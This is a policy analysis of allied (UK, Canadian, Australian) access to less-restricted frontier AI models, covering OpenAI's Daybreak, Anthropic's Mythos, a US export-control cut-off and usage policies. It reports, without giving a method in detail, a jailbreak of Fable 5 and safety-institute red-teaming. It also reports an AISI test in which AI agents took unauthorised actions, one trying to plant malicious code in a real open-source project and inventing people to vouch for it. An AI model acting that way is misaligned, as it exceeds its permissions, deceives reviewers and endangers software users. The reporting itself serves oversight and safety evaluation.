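ASD already uses American models. Bradshaw told the inquiry that her agency had access to "the most advanced frontier models available", but that this access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". She wanted companies to host models in Australia to make access more secure, and called the matter urgent.

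Her evidence suggests that no model of that standard was running on an Australian secret system in September 2026. A less advanced model could have been, since she was talking only about the best. In the published account, she did not explain whether ASD connects to the developers' ordinary data centres or to a secure system run by an American agency. If ASD uses the developers' data centres, it deals with the companies directly but probably cannot send them its secrets. An American agency's system might accept the secrets, but Australia would then rely on the US government.

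The Google and Amazon clouds are the strongest candidates for the four-part test. They have the kind of users the test requires, and Australia made both agreements directly with the companies. Neither passes on the public evidence, because no model is confirmed on either system, let alone one that refuses less. Anthropic's memorandum does not promise a model to any agency. GovAI delivers models, but they are ordinary ones for civil servants. ASD is the right kind of user and has working access to the best models, so its case depends on whether any of them have looser safeguards.

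## Have models that refuse less reached allied governments?

The head of ASD told a parliamentary inquiry in September 2026 that her agency had access to the most advanced American models. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve some of their cybersecurity models for vetted users. If ASD's access includes those, an allied intelligence agency already has AI that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests than the public versions.

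No agency in the UK, Canada or Australia appears to have said that it uses any of the several models OpenAI has trained to refuse fewer security requests. But in June 2026 OpenAI announced partnerships with Australia and Canada to give approved defenders access, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of CSE, has access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

### OpenAI's three levels of access

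Developers vet users for cybersecurity work because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. Someone who has repaired a flaw in a hospital's software may ask a model to attack a test copy to check that the repair works, and a criminal might send an identical request. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme therefore makes the model's restrictions depend partly on who is asking.

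OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, describes three levels:

- **GPT-5.5** with standard safeguards, for general use.
- **GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access**, the same model with filters that block fewer requests from verified defenders. It is for most defensive work, such as reviewing code for weaknesses, analysing malicious software and testing repairs.
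- **GPT-5.5-Cyber**, a separate model for specialists who attack systems with permission in order to find their weaknesses.

OpenAI says that even for approved users, its safeguards block malicious activity such as stealing passwords, hiding inside a system, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems. Because a model cannot easily check who owns a system, OpenAI also relies on stronger identity checks and closer control of accounts at the highest level.

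OpenAI trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to be much better at security work than GPT-5.5. An update in June also made it more capable. The updated model scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general-purpose models with looser filters, and Daybreak Red adds the specially trained ones. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives refusal figures, which Anthropic never did for Claude Gov. OpenAI tested how many advanced security requests each model would carry out, using requests that could help an attacker as much as a defender. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5%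 of them with its usual filters and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

Removing the filters made almost no difference for these requests, because the model was still trained to refuse them. Blue probably helps more with ordinary defensive work, which OpenAI says its filters sometimes block by mistake, but the company published no figure for that. The test is OpenAI's own and measures only whether a model carries out a request, not how well it does so. Still, a gap of more than 90 points is strong evidence that OpenAI can produce a version that refuses far less.

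### Who gets approved

As of the end of November 2026, OpenAI's help page for Daybreak has a separate application form for governments. The company may ask applicants about their organisation, their security skills and the work they plan to do. Approval is not guaranteed, even for organisations that buy other OpenAI products. Once an organisation is approved, an administrator has to turn on the reduced refusals for particular staff or projects. The organisation may use them only for its own security work, on systems it owns or has explicit permission to test.

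OpenAI also tries to stop people from stealing approved accounts. Since June it has required users of its most permissive models to log in by methods that resist phishing. It monitors use too, and makes users confirm in a legal statement that their work is authorised.

Approved staff reach the models through OpenAI's own services or, for some versions, through Amazon's cloud. This makes it hard to use the models on secret systems. A defence ministry could ask a model to check public software that the ministry also runs on its secret network, but it would need special approval to send the network's own code to an outside data centre. Customers approved for Daybreak who don't want OpenAI to keep their data have to arrange that separately.

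### From briefings to partnerships

In April 2026 OpenAI started briefing the Five Eyes governments on GPT-5.4-Cyber, the predecessor to GPT-5.5-Cyber. IT Brief Australia described it as a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defensive security work, with fewer restrictions on some tasks. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reported that the aim was to get the allies "vetted and signed up". US government applicants were going through the same checks as companies. The briefings may not have given officials access to the model.

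By 22 June OpenAI had gone further with some of them and, according to Axios, announced partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Anthropic's competing models were unavailable at the time, which gave OpenAI an opportunity. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published on 8 July, added the Netherlands to the list and called them all "Trusted Access for Cyber partnerships".

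The name suggests that approved officials in Canberra and Ottawa can get models that refuse less, but OpenAI did not say which agencies would take part, how many people would have access or which level they would get. Officials would have the ordinary model with looser filters if a partnership covers only the middle level, or a model that OpenAI retrained if it covers the highest. When the partnerships began, the retrained model was GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed 57.3% of the requests in OpenAI's later test. It refused far less than the ordinary model, but security researchers still complained about its refusals.

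The UK is on neither list. OpenAI wrote in July that it had "a growing and trusted partnership with the UK government around cyber, testing and evaluation". That sounds like an extension of its work with AISI, which the 2025 memorandum had already promised. The statement does not mention access for people who defend British networks. But the UK was among the allies that OpenAI set out to brief, and a British agency could apply through the government form without a national partnership. There is no public record that one has applied.

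OpenAI also seems to have offered some allies a more specialised model for biology. In July it said it had expanded trusted access to GPT-Rosalind for selected American and "allied" partners working on public health and defence against biological threats, but it did not name the allies.

### Confirmed use

The clearest cases of allied agencies using OpenAI's cyber models are in Europe. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reported in November that NATO's communications agency gives the alliance's core institutions access through Daybreak, and that they have used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, so this is far more than a small trial would need. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, and a Polish government team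 used them to help find six in a widely used brand of network equipment.

Zorz also lists France's cybersecurity agency, agencies in Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry that uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. None of the agencies he names is British, Canadian or Australian. The UK and Canada belong to NATO and benefit when its networks are safer, but NATO's access to the models does not extend to their own agencies. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes the work as protecting "Allied networks".

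OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says thousands of defenders use Daybreak in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including "defense organizations, and law enforcement organizations". It does not say where the defence organisations are, and they may all be American. OpenAI was then committing $1 billion to cheaper access, training and support, starting in the United States, and intended to extend the scheme to partner countries within weeks.

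US government bodies get better terms than allies are known to have. A week after that announcement, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) promised to approve every verified US government body for Daybreak Blue at half price. Security staff at these bodies can also request Daybreak Red. An allied government's access still depends on the terms of its partnership, which are not public, or on an individual application.

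The level of approval matters more now than it did in June. At the end of November, Blue approval reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and older models, but generally not on GPT-6.2 Astra, the most capable model, which requires Red approval. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval, even for organisations with Red, and OpenAI plans to withdraw GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027. An allied agency that got access in June and did nothing more could soon have a less useful version than it started with.

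### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The organisations were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. It did not release the model to the public.

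On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) did not name them, but said each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. The company chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

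Canada's AI minister, Solomon, told reporters the same day that the government was part of Project Glasswing and had access to Mythos "through the Canadian Cyber Security Centre", according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model* identifies this as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, CSE's cyber defence arm. This is the best evidence for any of the three countries, because a minister named both the model and the agency. He described work such as testing systems and protecting government services, but did not say that CSE's intelligence analysts could use the model.

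Australia's ASD told Information Age that it welcomed the project's expansion to include the Australian government and Australian companies, but did not say whether its own staff would use Mythos Preview. According to the same article, Anthropic had previously given the model to only two governments, those of the US and the UK. The British access may have been AISI's testing, since no other British agency has publicly confirmed having access. Citing the Financial Times, Capital Brief listed the UK among the countries with new partners in June, but those partners could be companies.

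Planned access can also be delayed for months. On 16 April 2026, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* that an Anthropic executive had said British financial institutions would get the model within days. Three months later, Seers reported for Reuters in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that British banks still could not use it.

It is debatable whether Mythos Preview counts as a model that refuses less. Anthropic withheld it because nobody had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a public release, so there was no public version to compare it with. The comparison is clearer for its successor, Mythos 5. Anthropic built it on the same underlying model as Fable 5, its public counterpart, and lifted some of the safeguards for vetted defenders, according to *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist,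 2026). Mythos 5 therefore meets the first condition of the four-part test, at least for cybersecurity.

But no agency in the three countries is known to have Mythos 5 for its own work. A US export-control order of 12 June forced Anthropic to disable both models, and Mythos 5 returned two weeks later for selected American organisations, as Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) reported. Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, again went only to approved American organisations at first. The public-sector scheme for Mythos 5.2 is also for US bodies. When ASD told the inquiry that it had the most advanced models, either it was not counting Mythos 5.1 or it had unannounced access.

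OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how widely to share such models. OpenAI argued in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026) that vetting many defenders is better than restricting advanced capabilities to "a very small group of approved partners". It did not name Anthropic, but the description fits Project Glasswing. Anthropic says it also wants hundreds of thousands of organisations to have such tools eventually, but that safeguards are not yet good enough. OpenAI's approach has so far been more useful to allies. By September, OpenAI had approved about ten times as many organisations as Anthropic had by June, and its partnerships continued while Mythos 5 was unavailable abroad.

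### AISI's access is for testing

AISI has closer access to unreleased American models than any other British body. By September 2025 Anthropic was giving government researchers models at several stages of development, versions that the public never saw, and internal information about its security. The researchers tried to get around the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes this work.

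AISI has had models with fewer restrictions than a normal customer would get. In a cyber test it reported in 2026, it turned off the developers' cyber safeguards and gave the models internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, the models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of which involved Mythos 5. In one case, an AI agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for the code. A human reviewer rejected it, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

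That does not mean the British government had Mythos 5 for its own work. AISI asks a model to break into a practice network to learn whether the model can do it and which safeguards fail. The findings might help the people who defend British networks to prepare, but they would need their own access to the model to look for flaws in those networks with it. AISI's arrangement with a developer does not automatically cover other agencies, and the developer can end it after one test or leave out the next model.

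Practice tests are also a limited guide to real operations. AISI tested Mythos Preview in the spring. In comments reported by The Record, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the model to a striker who scores freely against teams with no goalkeeper, because it had not yet faced strong defences.

In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, and comparable American organisations got access. British officials worried that US developers were becoming more protectionist. The Cabinet Office did not confirm or deny the report, but said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before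 its release.

Anthropic has not explained the decision. The motive may have been protectionism, or it may have been caution, since the company had paused some outside cyber tests after its models broke into real systems. Caution would not easily explain why American testers got the model, however. Ticong points out that AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 while its use was otherwise limited to American organisations, so a restriction on customers does not have to apply to testers.

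The table sets out what is public for each country.

| | UK | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI briefings on GPT-5.4-Cyber, April 2026 | Planned | Planned | Planned |
| OpenAI Trusted Access partnership | Not listed; has a partnership on "cyber, testing and evaluation" | Announced in June 2026 | Announced in June 2026 |
| Named agency that confirms using an OpenAI cyber model | None | None | None |
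| Mythos Preview | Government had it before June 2026; AISI tested it | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has access | Government admitted in June 2026; no user named |
| Mythos 5.1 at its release in September 2026 | No access; AISI reportedly could not test it | No access | No access |

### Meta's Llama and other open-weight models

An agency can retrain an open-weight model to refuse less without joining a vetted-access programme, as long as the model's licence allows the work. Meta's rules for its open-weight Llama models prohibit military use and espionage. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, and extended it to the governments of the other Five Eyes countries. In 2025 it added several European and Asian allies, as well as NATO and EU institutions.

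Meta did not change the model, so an agency that downloaded it got one that might refuse to summarise a report on missiles unless someone retrained it. In the United States, Scale AI retrained it on material such as military doctrine soon after the announcement, and offered the resulting version, Defense Llama, only on controlled US government systems. No British, Canadian or Australian agency appears to have announced an equivalent.

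The permission may still have been useful in ways nobody has published. Agencies don't have to tell Meta or the public what they do with a downloaded model, so a lack of announcements is weaker evidence here than for a contract. The British research fellows Meta is funding could also use Llama for their defence tools.

Open weights give an ally more control over refusals than any other route. But the Llama models that Meta opened to the Five Eyes in 2024 are far less capable than the current models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and retraining a model to refuse less does not make it better at finding flaws or understanding intelligence reports. An agency also needs its own engineers and processors, and must check that the retraining has not damaged the model in other ways.

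### Is a cyber model a defence model?

OpenAI's specialised cyber models clearly meet the test's first condition, because the company trained them to refuse less and published a figure that shows the effect. They are also useful to defence agencies, since CSE and ASD protect government networks and armed forces depend on software that an enemy will try to break into. At NATO's Crossed Swords exercise in 2026, participants used Daybreak to build and test AI agents for cyber operations, which is much closer to military work than anything known about the British, Canadian or Australian arrangements.

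But OpenAI designed these models for security specialists in general. A bank or a water company may qualify for them, and nothing suggests that a signals intelligence agency gets a different version. The rules also limit users to systems they own or have explicit permission to test. An agency could therefore test its own networks but probably not break into a foreign army's, unless OpenAI accepts a government warrant as permission. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it would.

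By contrast, Anthropic says it adapted Claude Gov for intelligence work and classified material as well as cybersecurity, so a cyber model gives an ally only part of what Claude Gov offers. CSE's network defenders may now have a model that helps them find flaws before an enemy does, but there is no public assurance that an analyst elsewhere in the agency has anything better than an ordinary model for a report on missiles.

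## Can the US government cut off allied access?

The US government can cut off allies from AI models that run on American companies' servers, and it did so in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both down worldwide. An ally with its own copy of a model could keep using it after such an order, but the copy would fall behind newer versions.

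### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. Fable 5 was the public version, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to vetted organisations. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to jailbreak Fable, or bypass its safeguards. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei resisted.

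The order reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on a Friday. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, while its other models kept working.

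Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Anthropic, it mostly consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Fable found several flaws this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write that exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in that result. S&P Global reported that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within Commerce, told Congress the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

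There was no independent standard for settling the disagreement. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the view of Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, that the United States has shown it can switch off a leading model but has no agreed rules for when it should. Days earlier, Amodei had argued that the government should have such a power, with protections against arbitrary use.

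### How using a model became an export

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters concern particular customers, while the one sent to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

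Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, although the order also shut out allied intelligence services.

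US export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods, because a foreign engineer who studies a controlled design in California could reproduce it at home without taking anything through customs. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States therefore counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Canadian employee who works directly with a model's weights in San Francisco could fall under this rule.

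It is much less clear that export controls cover a Canadian who only types questions into the model. The user sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in 2016 that having potential access to a technology does not count as a release. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS may not already have that power.

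Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Distillation is harder than that, so the Harvard essay doubts that it should count as a release when sharing object code does not.

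Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the order was lawful. That uncertainty does little to protect allies, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and a lawsuit takes much longer.

### What allied users lost

All users abroad lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks. Some organisations may also have lost tools without knowing that they ran on Fable. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents could send requests to a suspended model. A defence ministry that uses AI through another company's product could have the same problem.

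Canada certainly lost Fable 5 and any prospect of an early move to Mythos 5, but it is not clear from the public record whether the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also lost the earlier Mythos Preview. On 2 June, Canada's AI minister had confirmed access to Mythos through the centre. iPhone in Canada's *The US Govt Yanked Anthropic’s Top AI Models Offline* (2026) reported that the shutdown left the country's cybersecurity work "in limbo". But Canada had joined the programme when it offered Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said the order affected only Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

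The order also affected the European Union. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order ended the offer days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Carney responded on 14 June, on his way to a G7 summit in France. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said, according to Gillies and Ma (2026) in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be at fault if it failed to diversify. He compared the danger to the "model risk" behind the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. Ten days earlier, his government had launched a $2.3 billion AI strategy that included money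 for computing in Canada. It later agreed to buy a stake in Cohere.

The British government was more reserved. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had tested both models before their release and that the government was in touch with Washington, according to Parallel Parliament. She declined to discuss American export decisions.

### How each model came back

Mythos 5 was the first model to return, and it returned to American organisations. On 26 June the US Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Bove.

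That second letter may worry allies more than the first. The original order also took the models away from American businesses, which gave the US government a strong reason to end it. The exemption showed that the government could restore a model at home while foreign organisations waited, which would do the United States much less harm.

Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. With the filter, Fable 5 also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before and sent them to an older model.

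Anthropic's international partners did not automatically regain access to Mythos 5 along with Fable. The company said it was still coordinating with the government to widen access. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and still lacked access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

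The withdrawal also came with conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised designated US officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so those officials will have a chance to object before an ally receives such a model.

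### Pressure without an order

The US government can also delay access without using export law. On 26 June, OpenAI postponed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with officials. teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* quotes Altman as complaining, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

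OpenAI called the restriction temporary and warned that making it permanent would keep good tools from international partners and others. It was cooperating with an executive order of 2 June, under which developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before trusted partners receive it. The delay was fairly short, and by August OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 Sol to approved cyber defenders. But the company had agreed to the request, so an ally had no order to challenge in court.

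In the spring, the White House had also opposed a plan to expand Mythos access to about 120 organisations in total, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which cited Bloomberg. One reported reason was that computing power was short and wider access might leave less for the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

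About a month later, Anthropic added some 150 organisations, more than twice as many as in the disputed plan. It said this followed several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others. The objection therefore did not prevent the expansion, though it may have delayed it or affected which organisations were included.

### Four ways of holding a model

The effect of a future cut-off would depend on where the model runs and who supplies it. The table assumes an order that stops American companies from supplying models, updates and technical help to an ally but does not affect chip sales.

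| How the ally holds the model | What stops on the first day | What has decayed after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to an American developer's model | All use | No model remains; the work depends on whatever replaced it |
| Closed weights in an air-gapped cloud | New versions and the supplier's help | The model is out of date, and the cloud software lacks a year of fixes |
| Open weights on the ally's own machines | Nothing | The copy is out of date, but the ally can replace it if good new ones appear |
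| A non-US developer's model on the ally's own machines | Nothing | Little, if the developer keeps improving its models |

**Remote access** is the most exposed to a US cutoff. In June, customers could switch to an older Claude model because the order named only two models. A wider order could block the alternatives too. Hosting the model in Sydney or London might not help, since Merchant warns that the US government may have legal power over American cloud companies' equipment abroad. Australian law and contracts would give the Australian government grounds to resist, but she sees no guarantee that it would win.

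With **closed weights in an air-gapped cloud**, the analyst could still get a summary of her missile report the next morning, because the supplier has no connection through which to switch the model off. Legally, however, sending weights abroad looks much more like an export than answering a question does. The June order also covered transfers within a foreign country, so a similar order might make it illegal under US law for a ministry to pass its copy to another agency.

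The copy would not get worse at summarising over the year, though it would have no information about a new missile unless the analyst supplied documents. Cybersecurity is different, because defenders compete with attackers who may have newer models. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and a successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, so an agency with a frozen copy could soon miss flaws that others can find.

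**Open weights** are hard to recall once people around the world have downloaded them. American export rules also make an exception for widely distributed software, as the Harvard essay notes. But an agency that uses open weights usually starts with a weaker model. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, estimated in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

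If that gap held, new open models would catch up with a frozen copy of a leading closed model in about half a year. After a year, the ally might do better to replace its air-gapped Gemini or Claude with an open model. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Merchant rules out Chinese models for Australia's national security work. Developers could also stop publishing their best open models.

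**A non-US developer's model** is the only one of the four whose supplier could keep providing new versions and support. Cohere, for example, could continue to update a Canadian agency's model even if Washington ordered American developers to cut off allies. This would be harder if Washington also restricted chips, and an agency that used Cohere through an American cloud could lose access on the first day. Britain or Australia would also depend on another foreign government if they used a Canadian supplier, although spreading the risk may still be worthwhile.

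A fallback is useful only if staff have tested it and their software can work with it. The ministry's contract with Arondite for swappable models could help Britain with compatibility.

### What governments have promised

Home affairs, interior and security ministers from the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026 and agreed to work with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models". The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026) states that the purposes are to support secure innovation and strengthen cybersecurity.

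The United States joined this statement, which makes it politically useful to an ally that has to wait. But the ministers did not define "timely", name any models or agencies, or promise exemptions from export controls. They also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for more government scrutiny, which could eventually lead to more restrictions. Less than a week later, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners in Project Glasswing.

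The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal, signed on 18 September 2025, nine months before the cut-off, offers even less on access. Its AI section covers joint research, computing infrastructure, and cooperation between AISI and its American counterpart. The closest provision, in the White House's text of the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, is a plan to promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models", but this does not oblige Washington to allow any particular export.

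The deal is not legally binding, and cooperation under it must comply with national law, including export controls. It takes effect alongside progress on a separate trade agreement, and Merchant says this link allowed the United States to suspend the technology deal as punishment in an unrelated trade dispute. Either side can end the deal by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they cannot agree on a date.

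### Should Australia negotiate or build?

Merchant proposes negotiating better promises to address these weaknesses. In her August 2026 report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, she argues that Australia cannot build a leading model and should aim for "managed dependence" on the United States. She says Australia should seek access to the same models that Americans can use at home, and reliable computing in Australia for sensitive work.

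Her case against building is mainly about cost. One proposal calls for spending A$4.5–5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories", while she cites an estimate that developing a leading model costs around US$500 billion. She thinks the smaller sum would buy a model Australia doesn't need, because importing the best models is cheaper if the country can get them, and the domestic model would be too weak to replace them if it can't. She says Canada and France have invested heavily in Cohere and Mistral, but both companies have fallen further behind.

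She wants Australia to negotiate at three levels. Washington would exempt it from export controls on advanced models. Developers would promise timely releases, including on classified systems, without unreasonable restrictions on use. Cloud companies would guarantee computing capacity in return for favourable conditions for their data centres. The exemption has a precedent in AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, the UK and the US, under which Washington accepted Australia's export controls as comparable to its own and allowed licence-free defence trade.

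Australia would get these terms by becoming hard to replace. It could supply gallium, a metal used in chips, host the computers that train American models, and test models for national security risks. Merchant projects that Australia could provide 32% of the processed gallium produced outside China by 2028–29, or 55% with a second plant. She does not want the government to threaten to withhold any of these, because she thinks doing so would damage the trust that makes Australia valuable.

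June's events support her view that allies need explicit terms. The order made no exception for Five Eyes members or AUKUS partners, so existing trust did not protect them. But this also counts against relying on trust alone, because Washington can suspend any exemption it grants by agreement, and Australia would have nothing to threaten in return. The gallium plants and training centres would also take years to build, and her figures are based on every announced project opening on time and running at full capacity.

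Merchant's argument about weaker models is less convincing for everyday defence work. During a cut-off, an agency's only alternative to a domestic model may be no model at all. A model a year behind the leaders would be good enough for routine tasks, though her argument probably holds for finding software flaws before an enemy does.

Britain is trying a mixture of the two approaches. In the Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, said the institute could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans to build a "fully sovereign" leading model. Neither project has shown that it can match American developers at that price. The minister preferred "leverage", which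 means becoming essential to other parts of the AI industry, and pointed to a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. This is similar to Merchant's strategy but relies on chips instead of gallium.

A paper from the University of Surrey recommends both negotiating guarantees between governments and investing in whatever domestic capability a medium-sized country can afford. A defence agency could do this without training a new model. It could negotiate for the best American models and also keep a tested open-weight model on its secret network, which would cost a small fraction of what an AI factory does. The open-weight model would be less capable, but if the agency lost access to the American models, its analysts could keep working while the government tried to restore it.

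## Who decides what allied agencies may do with the models, and who checks?

An allied agency that uses an American model has to follow the developer's usage policy, along with any exceptions in the agency's contract, and the law of its own country. Independent inspectors check whether the agency obeys that law. Anthropic and OpenAI both make exceptions for governments and do not limit them to American ones, but each company decides which governments qualify.

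### What the developers forbid

Anthropic's usage policy bans several things that armies and intelligence agencies ordinarily do. Customers may not use Claude to track people without their consent, manage a battlefield, or operate software that aims and fires weapons. They also may not build tools that intercept communications without the system owner's permission, which a signals intelligence agency rarely has. The analyst's one-page summary of the missile report would probably be allowed, but asking Claude to keep a live map of the missile launchers might count as battlefield management.

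OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid the development, procurement and use of weapons. They also forbid any use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". The analyst would therefore need OpenAI's approval for her summary, even if a journalist could request the same summary without it.

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge in its AI Principles not to pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its contract for classified work at the Pentagon reportedly allows "all lawful use", so American law sets most of the limits.

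### Whether the exceptions cover allies

Anthropic says it may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor its restrictions to "that customer's public mission and legal authorities". This wording does not require the customer to be American, and a British agency's legal authorities would be those it has under British law. But the remaining restrictions and safeguards must be adequate "in Anthropic's judgment", so an allied agency can ask for an exception but is not entitled to one.

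Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, which announced the first exceptions in 2024, described the eligible agencies in similarly open terms, as "carefully selected government agencies". These agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, for example to combat human trafficking, detect covert influence campaigns or warn of possible military activity. An allied agency could get such an exception and still find that its model refuses requests, because Anthropic announced Claude Gov for American customers only.

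OpenAI is more explicit about allies. In its July 2026 national security principles, it says it expects to work with "the United States and its allies on national security uses of AI". It adds that being an ally "is not enough on its own", and that it will also consider how democratic a country is, how well it protects individual rights and who oversees its agencies. The UK, Canada and Australia should do well on those criteria.

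An OpenAI approval covers one partner and one use, under set conditions. If ASD had approval to look for flaws in its own networks, it would need another to analyse intercepted messages. OpenAI compares its decisions to case law, in which earlier cases guide later ones, but it promises to share the precedents only within the company. So a British agency may not know what OpenAI has allowed an Australian one to do. OpenAI can also narrow, suspend or end a partnership if it thinks a partner has persistently departed from the principles.

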